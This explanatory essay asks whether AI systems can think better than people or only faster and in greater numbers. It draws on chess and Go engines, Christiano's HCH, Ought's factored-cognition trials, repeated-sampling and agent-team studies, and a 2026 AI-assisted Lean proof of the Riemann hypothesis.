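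Quality of thought may also not fit on a single scale. Feynman credited his reputation for solving integrals, a common kind of calculus problem, to a technique he had taught himself from a book. Colleagues at leading universities brought him the integrals on which all their standard methods had failed. He didn't need to be cleverer than they were, because he had a different set of tools. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single scale for AI as well. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, and to make surprising errors even in subjects where they have superhuman insight.

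### Is quality only speed and memory?

The strongest argument against a distinct quality advantage comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that one simple machine can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the same rules. So if an AI system's thoughts are computations, a person could in principle work through them by hand.

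The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*David Deutsch*) that the brain can run any program, so its hardware limits only its speed and memory. He says people can add to both, because whatever technology lets a machine think fast could also speed up human thought. He therefore expects AI to be capable of the same range of thoughts as people. He contrasts this with the astronomer Martin Rees's view that extraterrestrials might understand things we can't, much as apes can't understand quantum mechanics.

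Deutsch also answers Bostrom's point about missing faculties. The part of the brain that produces mathematical insight exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so someone who lacks that part could use an artificial device that computes the same signals. He thinks it might even be possible to give an ape a human mind by changing its neurons in enough detail, although he considers the idea highly immoral.

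As the example of the ape shows, Deutsch agrees with Vinge that a mind can be stuck because of how it works, and that reprogramming or rewiring could free it. They disagree about whether people are stuck too. Deutsch thinks the human mind can already reach any explanation, though he knows that some people would have to learn a great deal first.

Patel challenged Deutsch with a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they absorbed the necessary culture, as his own relatives had learned languages they never expected to speak. He thought only people with brain defects were limited by their hardware. Patel wasn't convinced and cited the similar intelligence scores of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch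 replied that unknown differences in how adults treat children might explain those scores, and neither had the evidence to settle the matter.

Another objection is that nobody has unlimited memory. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, pointed out that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. People have finite brains, which they can't wipe and reprogram at will. The size of the ideas people can hold in mind limits which theories they can consider, so in practice a difference of quantity becomes one of quality. AI systems are finite too, but their limits may be much higher.

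Even with enough paper, the calculation would take far too long. A fairly small language model with 31 billion parameters needs about 62 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, or about three quarters of a word. A person doing one of these operations every ten seconds, day and night, would need almost 20,000 years. They could also follow every rule of arithmetic correctly without understanding the idea that the result expresses. The pencil-and-paper argument therefore shows that people can calculate everything, but it doesn't establish Deutsch's conclusion that they can understand everything.

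Deutsch's remedy is to add hardware to the brain. That may work one day, but the result would no longer be an ordinary human mind. His argument is about what Bostrom calls indirect reach, or what people could eventually do after improving themselves, while the quality advantage is about direct reach. Deutsch concedes that no brain could solve certain versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe.

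### Sorting a billion items

Sorting illustrates how a better method of thinking compares with a faster mind. Suppose someone has to sort a shuffled pile of numbered cards. The obvious method is to search the pile for the lowest card, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. With *n* cards, this takes *n* searches of up to *n* cards each, or roughly *n*² steps.

A better method starts by putting the cards into sorted pairs. It then merges the pairs into sorted groups of four, the fours into groups of eight, and so on. Merging two sorted groups is easy, because the lowest remaining card is always at the front of one of them. The groups double in size each round, so the number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of *n*. A thousand cards need ten rounds, and each round handles every card about once, which makes about 10,000 steps.

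| Items | Steps with the obvious method | Steps with merging | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 10<sup>18</sup> | 30 billion | 33 million |

At a billion steps a second, a computer would take about 32 years to sort a billion items by the obvious method and 30 seconds by merge sort.

A fast enough machine can make up for a bad method on a pile of any given size, so Deutsch's side is right in principle. But the larger the pile, the more extra speed the machine needs. A machine that uses the obvious method and is 10,000 times faster falls behind above about 174,000 items, and one that is a million times faster falls behind at about 25 million.

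A good method helps much more with other problems. A salesman visiting 30 cities and returning home has about 4.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible routes. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need roughly 10,000 times the age of the universe to check them all. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that avoids recalculating the parts that many routes share. It takes about a trillion steps, or 16 minutes on the same computer. No one could build a processor fast enough to make up for not knowing this method. As Deutsch says, even this method becomes hopeless with enough cities.

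If a machine's processor becomes twice as fast, every calculation takes half as long, but a better method may make one task a million times quicker and leave all the others unchanged. To an outside observer, a system with many new methods would seem suddenly able to do things it had never done, even if its processor had not changed.

These examples have limits as a model of genius. People invented both methods, and a teenager can learn merge sort in a few minutes, so finding a better method can take far more ability than using it. Some problems also have no clever solution. If a combination lock gives no clue about how close a guess is, the codes have to be tried one by one, and even the cleverest possible mind has no advantage over a dull one that is equally fast.

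### Is there a ceiling?

If many real tasks resemble the lock, a mind far better than ours might not achieve much more than we do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in 2025. They accept that machines far outperform people in chess, largely because people are slow. But they think that in many other fields, outcomes depend so much on chance that skilled people already perform close to the best possible level. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple software.

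The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar view in 2026. He describes intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and that efficiency has a maximum. He compares becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly round. He thinks smart people are fairly close to the limit. Machines would still have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get much of that benefit from external tools.

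Chaotic systems are the best argument for a limit on what better thinking can achieve. In such a system, small measurement errors grow at a steady rate until they ruin the forecast, even for a better thinker. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because the smaller error would grow back to its original size after about ten doublings.

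However, people are poor judges of where the ceiling on performance is. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins. Human efforts had levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy, which someone could easily have mistaken for the natural limit before AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. Theorem proving is another of the essay's examples, and a strong one, because AI has recently found proofs for long-open problems. People with computers had worked on both kinds of problem for years, so a lack of thinking time probably doesn't fully explain why they fell short.

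Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who are using AI. The reply objects that this is true by definition, since it counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in the people who use it. Chess has already provided a test. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted games between teams that each paired a human with a computer, and argued for years that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the reply, the human stopped being useful around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person in such a team can now hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they consider chess unusual.

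A low ceiling might not matter much in a contest, either. Someone who wins 52 percent of a thousand even-money bets finishes 40 stakes ahead on average, which is a lot of money if the stakes are high. And some outcomes that look like chance may follow patterns too complicated for people to write down. Linguists never found a compact set of rules for ordinary conversation, yet language models learned to converse. The ceiling objection is probably right about some important tasks, such as long-range weather forecasting, but nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which tasks have a low ceiling.

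### What a chess rating measures

Board games are unlike most human work, but they allow exact comparisons between people and machines. Chess players have Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who designed the system. The expected score depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If the stronger player's rating is higher by *D*, that player's expected score per game is:

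expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

Equally rated players each expect to score half a point per game. A player rated 200 higher than their opponent expects 0.76, and one rated 400 higher expects 0.91. *Superhuman intelligence already exists* lists typical ratings. A beginner might have 1000 and a strong club player 1800. Kasparov had 2795 when he lost to Deep Blue, Carlsen's record is 2882, and the best chess engines are above 3600. The table applies the formula to these ratings.

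| Stronger side | Weaker side | Rating gap | Weaker side's expected points in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen at his peak | Kasparov in 1997 | 87 | 377 |
| Best engine | Carlsen at his peak | 718 | 16 |
| Strong club player | Beginner | 800 | 10 |
| Carlsen at his peak | Strong club player | 1,082 | 2 |
| Best engine | Strong club player | 1,800 | 0.03 |

Carlsen could expect about three draws and no wins in a hundred games against the best engine. But his rating is further above a strong club player's than the best engine's is above his. The comparison is rough, because engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines. Chess itself may also limit how high ratings can go. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player could not score much more than half a point per game against a nearly perfect one, so its rating couldn't rise far above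 the engines'.

Chess engines may beat people because they think better, or only because they think faster. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), Stockfish 18, the strongest engine at the time, evaluates millions of positions a second. A person considers very few. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of an engine's thinking time adds 50 to 70 rating points, with smaller gains for stronger engines. If Carlsen gained 60 points from every doubling, he would need about 12 doublings to catch up, or roughly 4,000 times as long. A move that usually took him three minutes would take more than eight days.

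That calculation favors Carlsen because it assumes he would keep improving at that rate, and nobody knows whether a person would. A player who has overlooked an idea for an hour may still overlook it after a week. If Carlsen's gains stopped after five or six doublings, the engine would have a quality advantage in the strict sense, because no amount of extra time would close the gap.

Engines also differ in how they use their time. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. In matches reported in 2018, it clearly beat the Stockfish of the day, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero did much more arithmetic for each position, so it wasn't necessarily using less computation, but it won because it judged positions better.

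### Move 37

The best-known example of a machine producing an original idea comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, contrary to players' traditional principles for that stage of the game. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen the move about one time in 10,000.

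If that estimate applied independently to every expert, a crowd of 10,000 would have a 63 percent chance of including someone who suggested the move. But the crowd would then have had to pick it from all the suggestions, and experts who saw it on the board doubted it at first. AlphaGo could both think of the move and judge it. Adding people would have helped much more with thinking of the move than with judging it, because a majority who share the same principles will tend to reject whatever violates them.

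However, an unlikely move doesn't prove superhuman thought, because people can find such moves too. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also estimated to be a one-in-10,000 choice for a human. The more important difference may be that AlphaGo could find and assess such moves reliably.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People might still be able to learn an idea that no person has had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

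AlphaZero represents each position inside its network as a list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred in a position with lines it had rejected, looking for patterns in the numbers that were consistently stronger along the preferred line. They treated each such pattern as a concept. They could then find other positions where the same pattern separated good play from bad, and use those as puzzles.

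To find which concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the puzzles for each concept and tested whether it then chose better moves in new ones. This removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They also dropped concepts that they could describe just as well using patterns from human games.

One puzzle shows what the remaining ideas were like. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was the pawn, but its advance had weakened Black's king. White could now give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

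Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but this combination was new. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations, which AlphaZero lacks, about which ideas matter in which positions. Other research on chess networks fits this. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts without ever seeing a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers that make it play so well. A chess network may therefore start with concepts like ours and go on to develop others that people have no names for.

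The grandmasters first tried a set of puzzles without help. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players raised their score on the puzzles from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. So some of the best players in the world seem to have learned something from a few dozen examples, though they still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

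The evidence is thin. Only four grandmasters took part, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. They had trained some of their AI students on random positions to check for a general effect of this kind, but no grandmaster did the same for comparison. And because they selected teachable concepts, the results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

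Explanations in words might help people learn more, but good ones are hard to produce. An engine's evaluation gives the best move but not the idea behind it. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tested eight language models as interpreters and found that they often relied on superficial features of a position instead of ideas that a player could use elsewhere.

Go players have had a decade to learn from machines. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researcher Marc Lanctot recalls his delight at a 2023 paper which found that human play had improved since superhuman programs appeared. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another. When this dependence is strong, a move in one place can change the situation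 in several others. It was roughly stable until 2007, rose from 2008 as Go programs improved, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory. It has since settled above its pre-2008 level, close to that of a strong engine.

Random moves produced even more interdependence for most of the game, so a complicated board isn't in itself a sign of skill. But professionals now seem willing to play positions that their predecessors would have simplified, though they don't handle these positions as well as the machines do. Cerioli and colleagues found that in evenly balanced games, people made more errors as the fighting built up, while the engines' error rates seemed to stay low.

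## Whether many weaker AI systems can replace a stronger one

Researchers can test whether many weaker AI models can match a stronger one by running as many copies of the weaker model as they like and comparing them with the stronger model on the same problems. This is easier than testing people, since nobody can assemble ten thousand average physicists who have never heard of general relativity. Such tests can show when many copies make up for lower ability, but the stronger model is only somewhat better, so they can't settle whether a superintelligence could solve problems that no number of ordinary minds would.

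Researchers have tried splitting a question into small pieces, attempting the same question many times, and having several AI agents work as a team.

### A tree of people consulting one another

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a hypothetical scheme for answering hard questions, which he called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who may pass smaller parts to further copies, and so on. Each copy has only a short time to think. To prove a theorem, for example, the first person might see that it follows from three simpler results and ask a different copy to prove each one. Any copy who can prove its result does so, and the others split theirs again.

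In practice, AI models would take the place of the copies. It is easier to train a model to imitate ten minutes of a person's work than ten years of it, because there are far more examples to learn from. A large enough tree of such models might answer questions that none of them could answer alone. This works only if somebody can split almost any hard problem into pieces that others can solve without seeing the rest. Research on whether that is possible is called factored cognition.

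A reader asked Christiano what a ten-level tree of people could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. He guessed that, with a small extension of the scheme, it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, though he said this was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. The reader was doubtful, since one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people, who would together do three million years of thinking. Even if Christiano is right, it doesn't follow that ten thousand people would be enough.

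### Ought's trials with people

Ought (2018), a research non-profit, built software to test factored cognition with human volunteers. One tool, Mosaic, split questions into a tree of subquestions. Another, Relay, had people work on the same problem one after another, each with a strict time limit.

In autumn 2018, 103 programmers used the relay method on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematics and programming. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes to read what earlier programmers had written and add to it. According to *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, they solved four of the 40 problems they started, working for 48 hours in total.

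One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 48 hours should have been enough to solve at least 32. But the comparison is unfair to the relays, because 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer and may have stopped too soon. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person.

Much of the trouble came from having to catch up. One player remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read. Players made more progress when they had a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. In the longest chain, 41 people worked for nearly seven hours and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code. To find it, somebody had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short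 for that.

In a later trial, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument if each saw only one step. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Other people then judged single steps without seeing the review, and the group accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound.

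The trial collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. The group classified 69 percent of the claims correctly, compared with 55 percent when people saw a claim without any argument. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results, and other rules gave figures as low as 55 percent. People disagreed widely about the same steps.

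One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this was hard to show in a short quotation because the evidence was spread across the text. Splitting the task kept the judges from seeing that evidence.

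### A million steps without a mistake

AI models have done much better on a task that is easy to divide. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles Shaw gave her students, with 20 discs. The solution takes more than a million moves. MAKER treated each move as a separate task and had copies of a model vote on it.

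Voting can make a system far more reliable on long tasks. A model that gets 99 percent of moves right would complete a thousand moves without a mistake only about once in 23,000 attempts. Suppose instead that independent copies of the model vote on each move until one answer is four votes ahead, and that there is only one plausible wrong answer. The wrong answer then wins about once in 100 million moves, so the system has a 99 percent chance of completing a million moves without a mistake.

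Using many copies made the system more reliable, but it didn't add any insight. People already knew how to break the puzzle into easy moves, and each copy could nearly always find the next move.

### Many tries at the same problem

The simplest way to use many copies is repeated sampling, in which researchers give a model the same problem repeatedly. The answers vary because the model picks each token partly at random. If the tries are independent, Lorge and Solomon's formula gives the chance that at least one succeeds, as it does for groups of people. "Coverage" is the share of problems that at least one try solves.

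Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 tries per problem. On a standard test of repairing real software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the problems in one try and 56 percent in 250. The best system of the time solved 43 percent in one try. Coverage often followed this formula fairly closely:

coverage ≈ exp(*ak*<sup>*b*</sup>)

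*k* is the number of tries, and *a* and *b* are negative numbers that researchers fit to the data. Fitting this curve to the two DeepSeek results gives 32 percent for ten tries, 50 percent for a hundred and 65 percent for a thousand, so each further gain takes about ten times as many tries as the last.

The share of problems a model solves grows slowly with more tries because problems differ in difficulty. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of contest programming problems in one try and 7.1 percent in 10,000. With a 0.02 percent chance on every problem, it would have solved 86 percent of them in 10,000 tries. A few problems must have accounted for most of its successes, and it had almost no chance on the rest. Models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 tries.

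### When nobody can pick out the right try

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but the right answer still has to be picked out. A computer can do this by running tests on a program or checking a formal proof. Brown and colleagues had no such check for ordinary mathematics problems, so they tried taking the most common answer and having another model score the answers. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

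Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer in 5 percent of its tries and the same wrong answer in 30 percent, the wrong one will almost certainly beat it in a vote among 10,000 tries. Coverage can also exaggerate what a model understands. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 57 percent of the same kind of mathematics problems at least once in 10,000 tries, up from 0.27 percent with one try. Only the final answer counted, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses.

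The judge that picks the answer only has to be slightly better than chance, if it can compare the answers many times independently. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) consider a judge that prefers a right answer to a wrong one with probability ½ + *σ*. If the judge makes *r* independent comparisons of the two answers and the majority decides, the chance of a mistake is at most *e*<sup>−2*rσ*²</sup>. For a judge that is right 60 percent of the time, *σ* is 0.1, and with 230 comparisons the chance of a mistake is at most about 1 percent.

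However, the comparisons have to be independent, and a model that misunderstands an answer may misunderstand it every time. If *σ* is zero, more comparisons don't help. Better information can raise *σ*. In one experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues let the judging model look at the rest of the software it was helping to repair, which raised *σ* from 0.04 to 0.09. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent with the same proposed repairs.

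### Weaker models against stronger ones

Several studies from 2026 allow a direct comparison between a weaker model with many tries and a stronger one with a single try. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used tasks that a model does by typing commands, such as configuring a server. It compared two models small enough to run on a personal computer with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 500 software repairs. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models released before September 2024 with later ones on hard problems from programming contests.

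The table gives the percentage of problems solved, starting with the DeepSeek result from 2024. The fourth column is for cases where a model had to choose among the tries without knowing which were right.

| Task and weaker model | One try | At least one of many tries | After a model chose | Stronger model, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9 | 56 (250 tries) | – | 43 |
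| Computer tasks, Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 84.0 (32 tries) | – | 72.8 |
| Computer tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 85.0 (32 tries) | 54.2 | 72.8 |
| Harder computer tasks, Tmax-9B | 31.5 | 61.8 (32 tries) | – | 62.3 |
| Harder computer tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 56.2 (32 tries) | 35.8 | 62.3 |
| Software repair, GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0 | 79.0 (8 tries) | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Hard contest problems, models before September 2024 | 3.8 | 7.0 (10 tries) | – | 27.6 |

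When the best of 32 tries by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was always selected, it beat a single try by GLM-5.2 on the easier computer tasks and roughly equalled it or fell a little short on the harder ones. Most of that gain disappeared when Qwen3.5-9B had to choose among its own tries. On one task it rated 31 of its 32 tries as successful when only one was. GLM-5.2 chose better from the same tries and reached 64.6 percent on the easier tasks, which was still below its score from trying each task once itself.

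GPT-5.4 nano came closest to replacing a stronger model in practice. It proposed eight repairs for each task, and copies of a model criticised them and then compared the survivors in pairs. The system's score matched the published score of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, at a similar cost of about a dollar per task, though the two scores came from different set-ups. More proposals would hardly have helped, since sixteen raised coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct proposal, only to 79.2 percent. Of the tasks the system failed, 89 percent had no correct repair among the eight proposals.

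Sunkaraneni and colleagues call problems that a model has no chance of solving "blind spots". As the number of tries grows, coverage approaches 100 percent minus the share of blind spots. A plateau doesn't prove that the remaining problems are blind spots, because problems with a one-in-a-million chance of being solved on each try would look the same after 16 tries. The difference may not matter to anyone paying for the tries.

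The hard contest problems are the clearest case in which many tries by older models fell short. In a simulation by Meng and colleagues, ten independent tries by these models would have solved about 19.6 percent of the problems, but their ten actual tries solved only 7.0 percent. A model that failed a problem once tended to fail it every time, much as people who share an education tend to have the same ideas. But the study covers only ten tries, and the newer models did more computation in each one, so part of their advantage came from thinking longer.

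### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide up a job and talk to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. Agents in the first kind worked separately and pooled their results, those in the second reported to a coordinator, those in the third discussed the task among themselves, and those in the fourth did both of the latter. The study covered nine models and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computation budget.

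Teams did best at financial analysis. Teams with a coordinator succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for single agents, a relative gain of 81 percent. One agent could read the news while a second read a company's filings and a third examined its operations.

Teams did worst at planning how to make objects in the video game Minecraft. Single agents succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.0 to 34.6 percent for the four kinds of team. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and messaging each other used up computation the agents needed for thinking.

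Across all the tasks, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed about 45 percent of the time, because there was less to gain and coordination took as much work as before. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it predicts less than half of the variation in results, and two of the six task sets contained just 20 tasks.

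Larger teams have the same problem. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that build web applications. (*The Mythical Man-Month* is a 1975 book in which the engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.) Each agent used fewer tokens as teams grew to about eight agents, then more as coordination took up more of the work. Token counts don't show whether larger teams built better applications or finished sooner.

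### One long line of thought or many short ones

With 100,000 tokens, an AI system could produce one long line of thought or ten separate ones of 10,000 tokens each. At 100 tokens a second, the long one takes about 17 minutes, while the ten short ones take less than two if they run in parallel. The short ones give ten chances to succeed, but none of them can build on the results of another.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the best evidence on whether a team of agents or a single agent does better with the same amount of compute, because they gave single agents more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone. Teams did better on finance, where the pieces were separate, and single agents did better on planning, where each action depended on the one before. But teams also used tokens on messages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking in parallel.

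Thinking longer doesn't always help either. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested methods that have a model review and rewrite its own answer, using fairly small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With equal computation, these methods did worse than a vote among independent answers in all twelve comparisons. A model that can't tell whether its answer is wrong may well replace a right answer with a wrong one. This weakness may shrink as models improve. Asking a model to pick the best of its own eight answers clearly hurt results with smaller models, but with a 7-billion-parameter model the loss was only about two percentage points and could have been chance.

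A better method can beat repeated attempts with a worse one. *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes a system that answers difficult research questions by searching documents in a structured way. The system answered 73.3 percent of 150 questions correctly. A rival system, SLEUTH, ran eight times on each question, using 12 percent more computation, and a vote among its answers got 64.7 percent right. Choosing the best run for each question would have raised that to only 70.0 percent.

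Researchers can also use the same amount of computation for a few tries by a large model or more tries by a small one. Brown and colleagues compared two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On three sets of mathematics problems, the small model always solved a larger share in at least one try for the same computation. On contest programming, the large model was almost always the better choice. Extra tries helped more where the small model already had a reasonable chance of success.

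### Does answer checking explain the difference?

How well many weaker systems can replace a stronger one depends largely on whether their answers can be checked. Larger numbers made up for lower ability most convincingly in software, where tests can pick out a working program, and much less in mathematics problems where nobody could tell which answer was right. But checking does not explain everything, because the older models had a perfect check on the hard contest problems and still solved only a quarter as many in ten tries as newer models solved in one.

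The timing of the check also matters. Project Euler players learn at once whether a final answer is correct, yet the relay teams solved only four problems, because they had no such way to check a half-finished program. MAKER's copies, by contrast, could agree on the right move at every step. Both results fit the earlier calculation that a group of people needs far fewer members if they can recognise each right step.

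Stronger models are better at checking answers. GLM-5.2 picked better attempts than the small models did from the same set. A group of weak models that relies on a strong one to choose among its answers therefore hasn't fully replaced the stronger system.

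## What AI results in mathematics and physics show

The experiments comparing many copies of a weak model with a stronger one used problems with known solutions. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These results are better evidence on whether AI thinks better than people or only works faster and in greater numbers. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

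### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its simplest form, which concerns how far the prime numbers stray from a random pattern. If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, there would be about 78,630 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that this kind of estimate, for the primes up to *n*, is never off by much more than √*n*, which is 1,000 in this case. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

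On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a family of related functions that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, so the work took just under six weeks. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035. *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that people and AI together might solve it by 2050.

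Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two methods that worked on a much simpler problem, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

His main example concerns an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that was zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. The methods from the simpler problem led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would serve as the counterpart to one repetition.

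They then had to decide how long to make the chain. A longer chain gives a stronger result, but it introduces errors that grow with the square of its length. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested √*X* lifts, which turned out to be right. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

This is the recollection of one man, who works for the company that makes Claude. But he credits both himself and Claude with important ideas, and *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on AI and mathematics, also concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones, needed its human guide's expertise. The proof therefore can't show what Claude would have done alone.

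### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it ran to about 17.4 million lines. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) counts 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Within two days, volunteers had confirmed that the whole archive compiled, that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that it proved the hypothesis as Lean's official library defines it. Four checking programs written independently of Lean's own also accepted the proof. The organisations that maintain Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in it the day after its release.

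Claude also drafted a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but Alpöge considered it unreadable "slop" and did not release it. In his note, he said it was more than 250,000 pages long, and many news reports repeated this figure. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the figure a joke and that the draft had about 60,000 pages.

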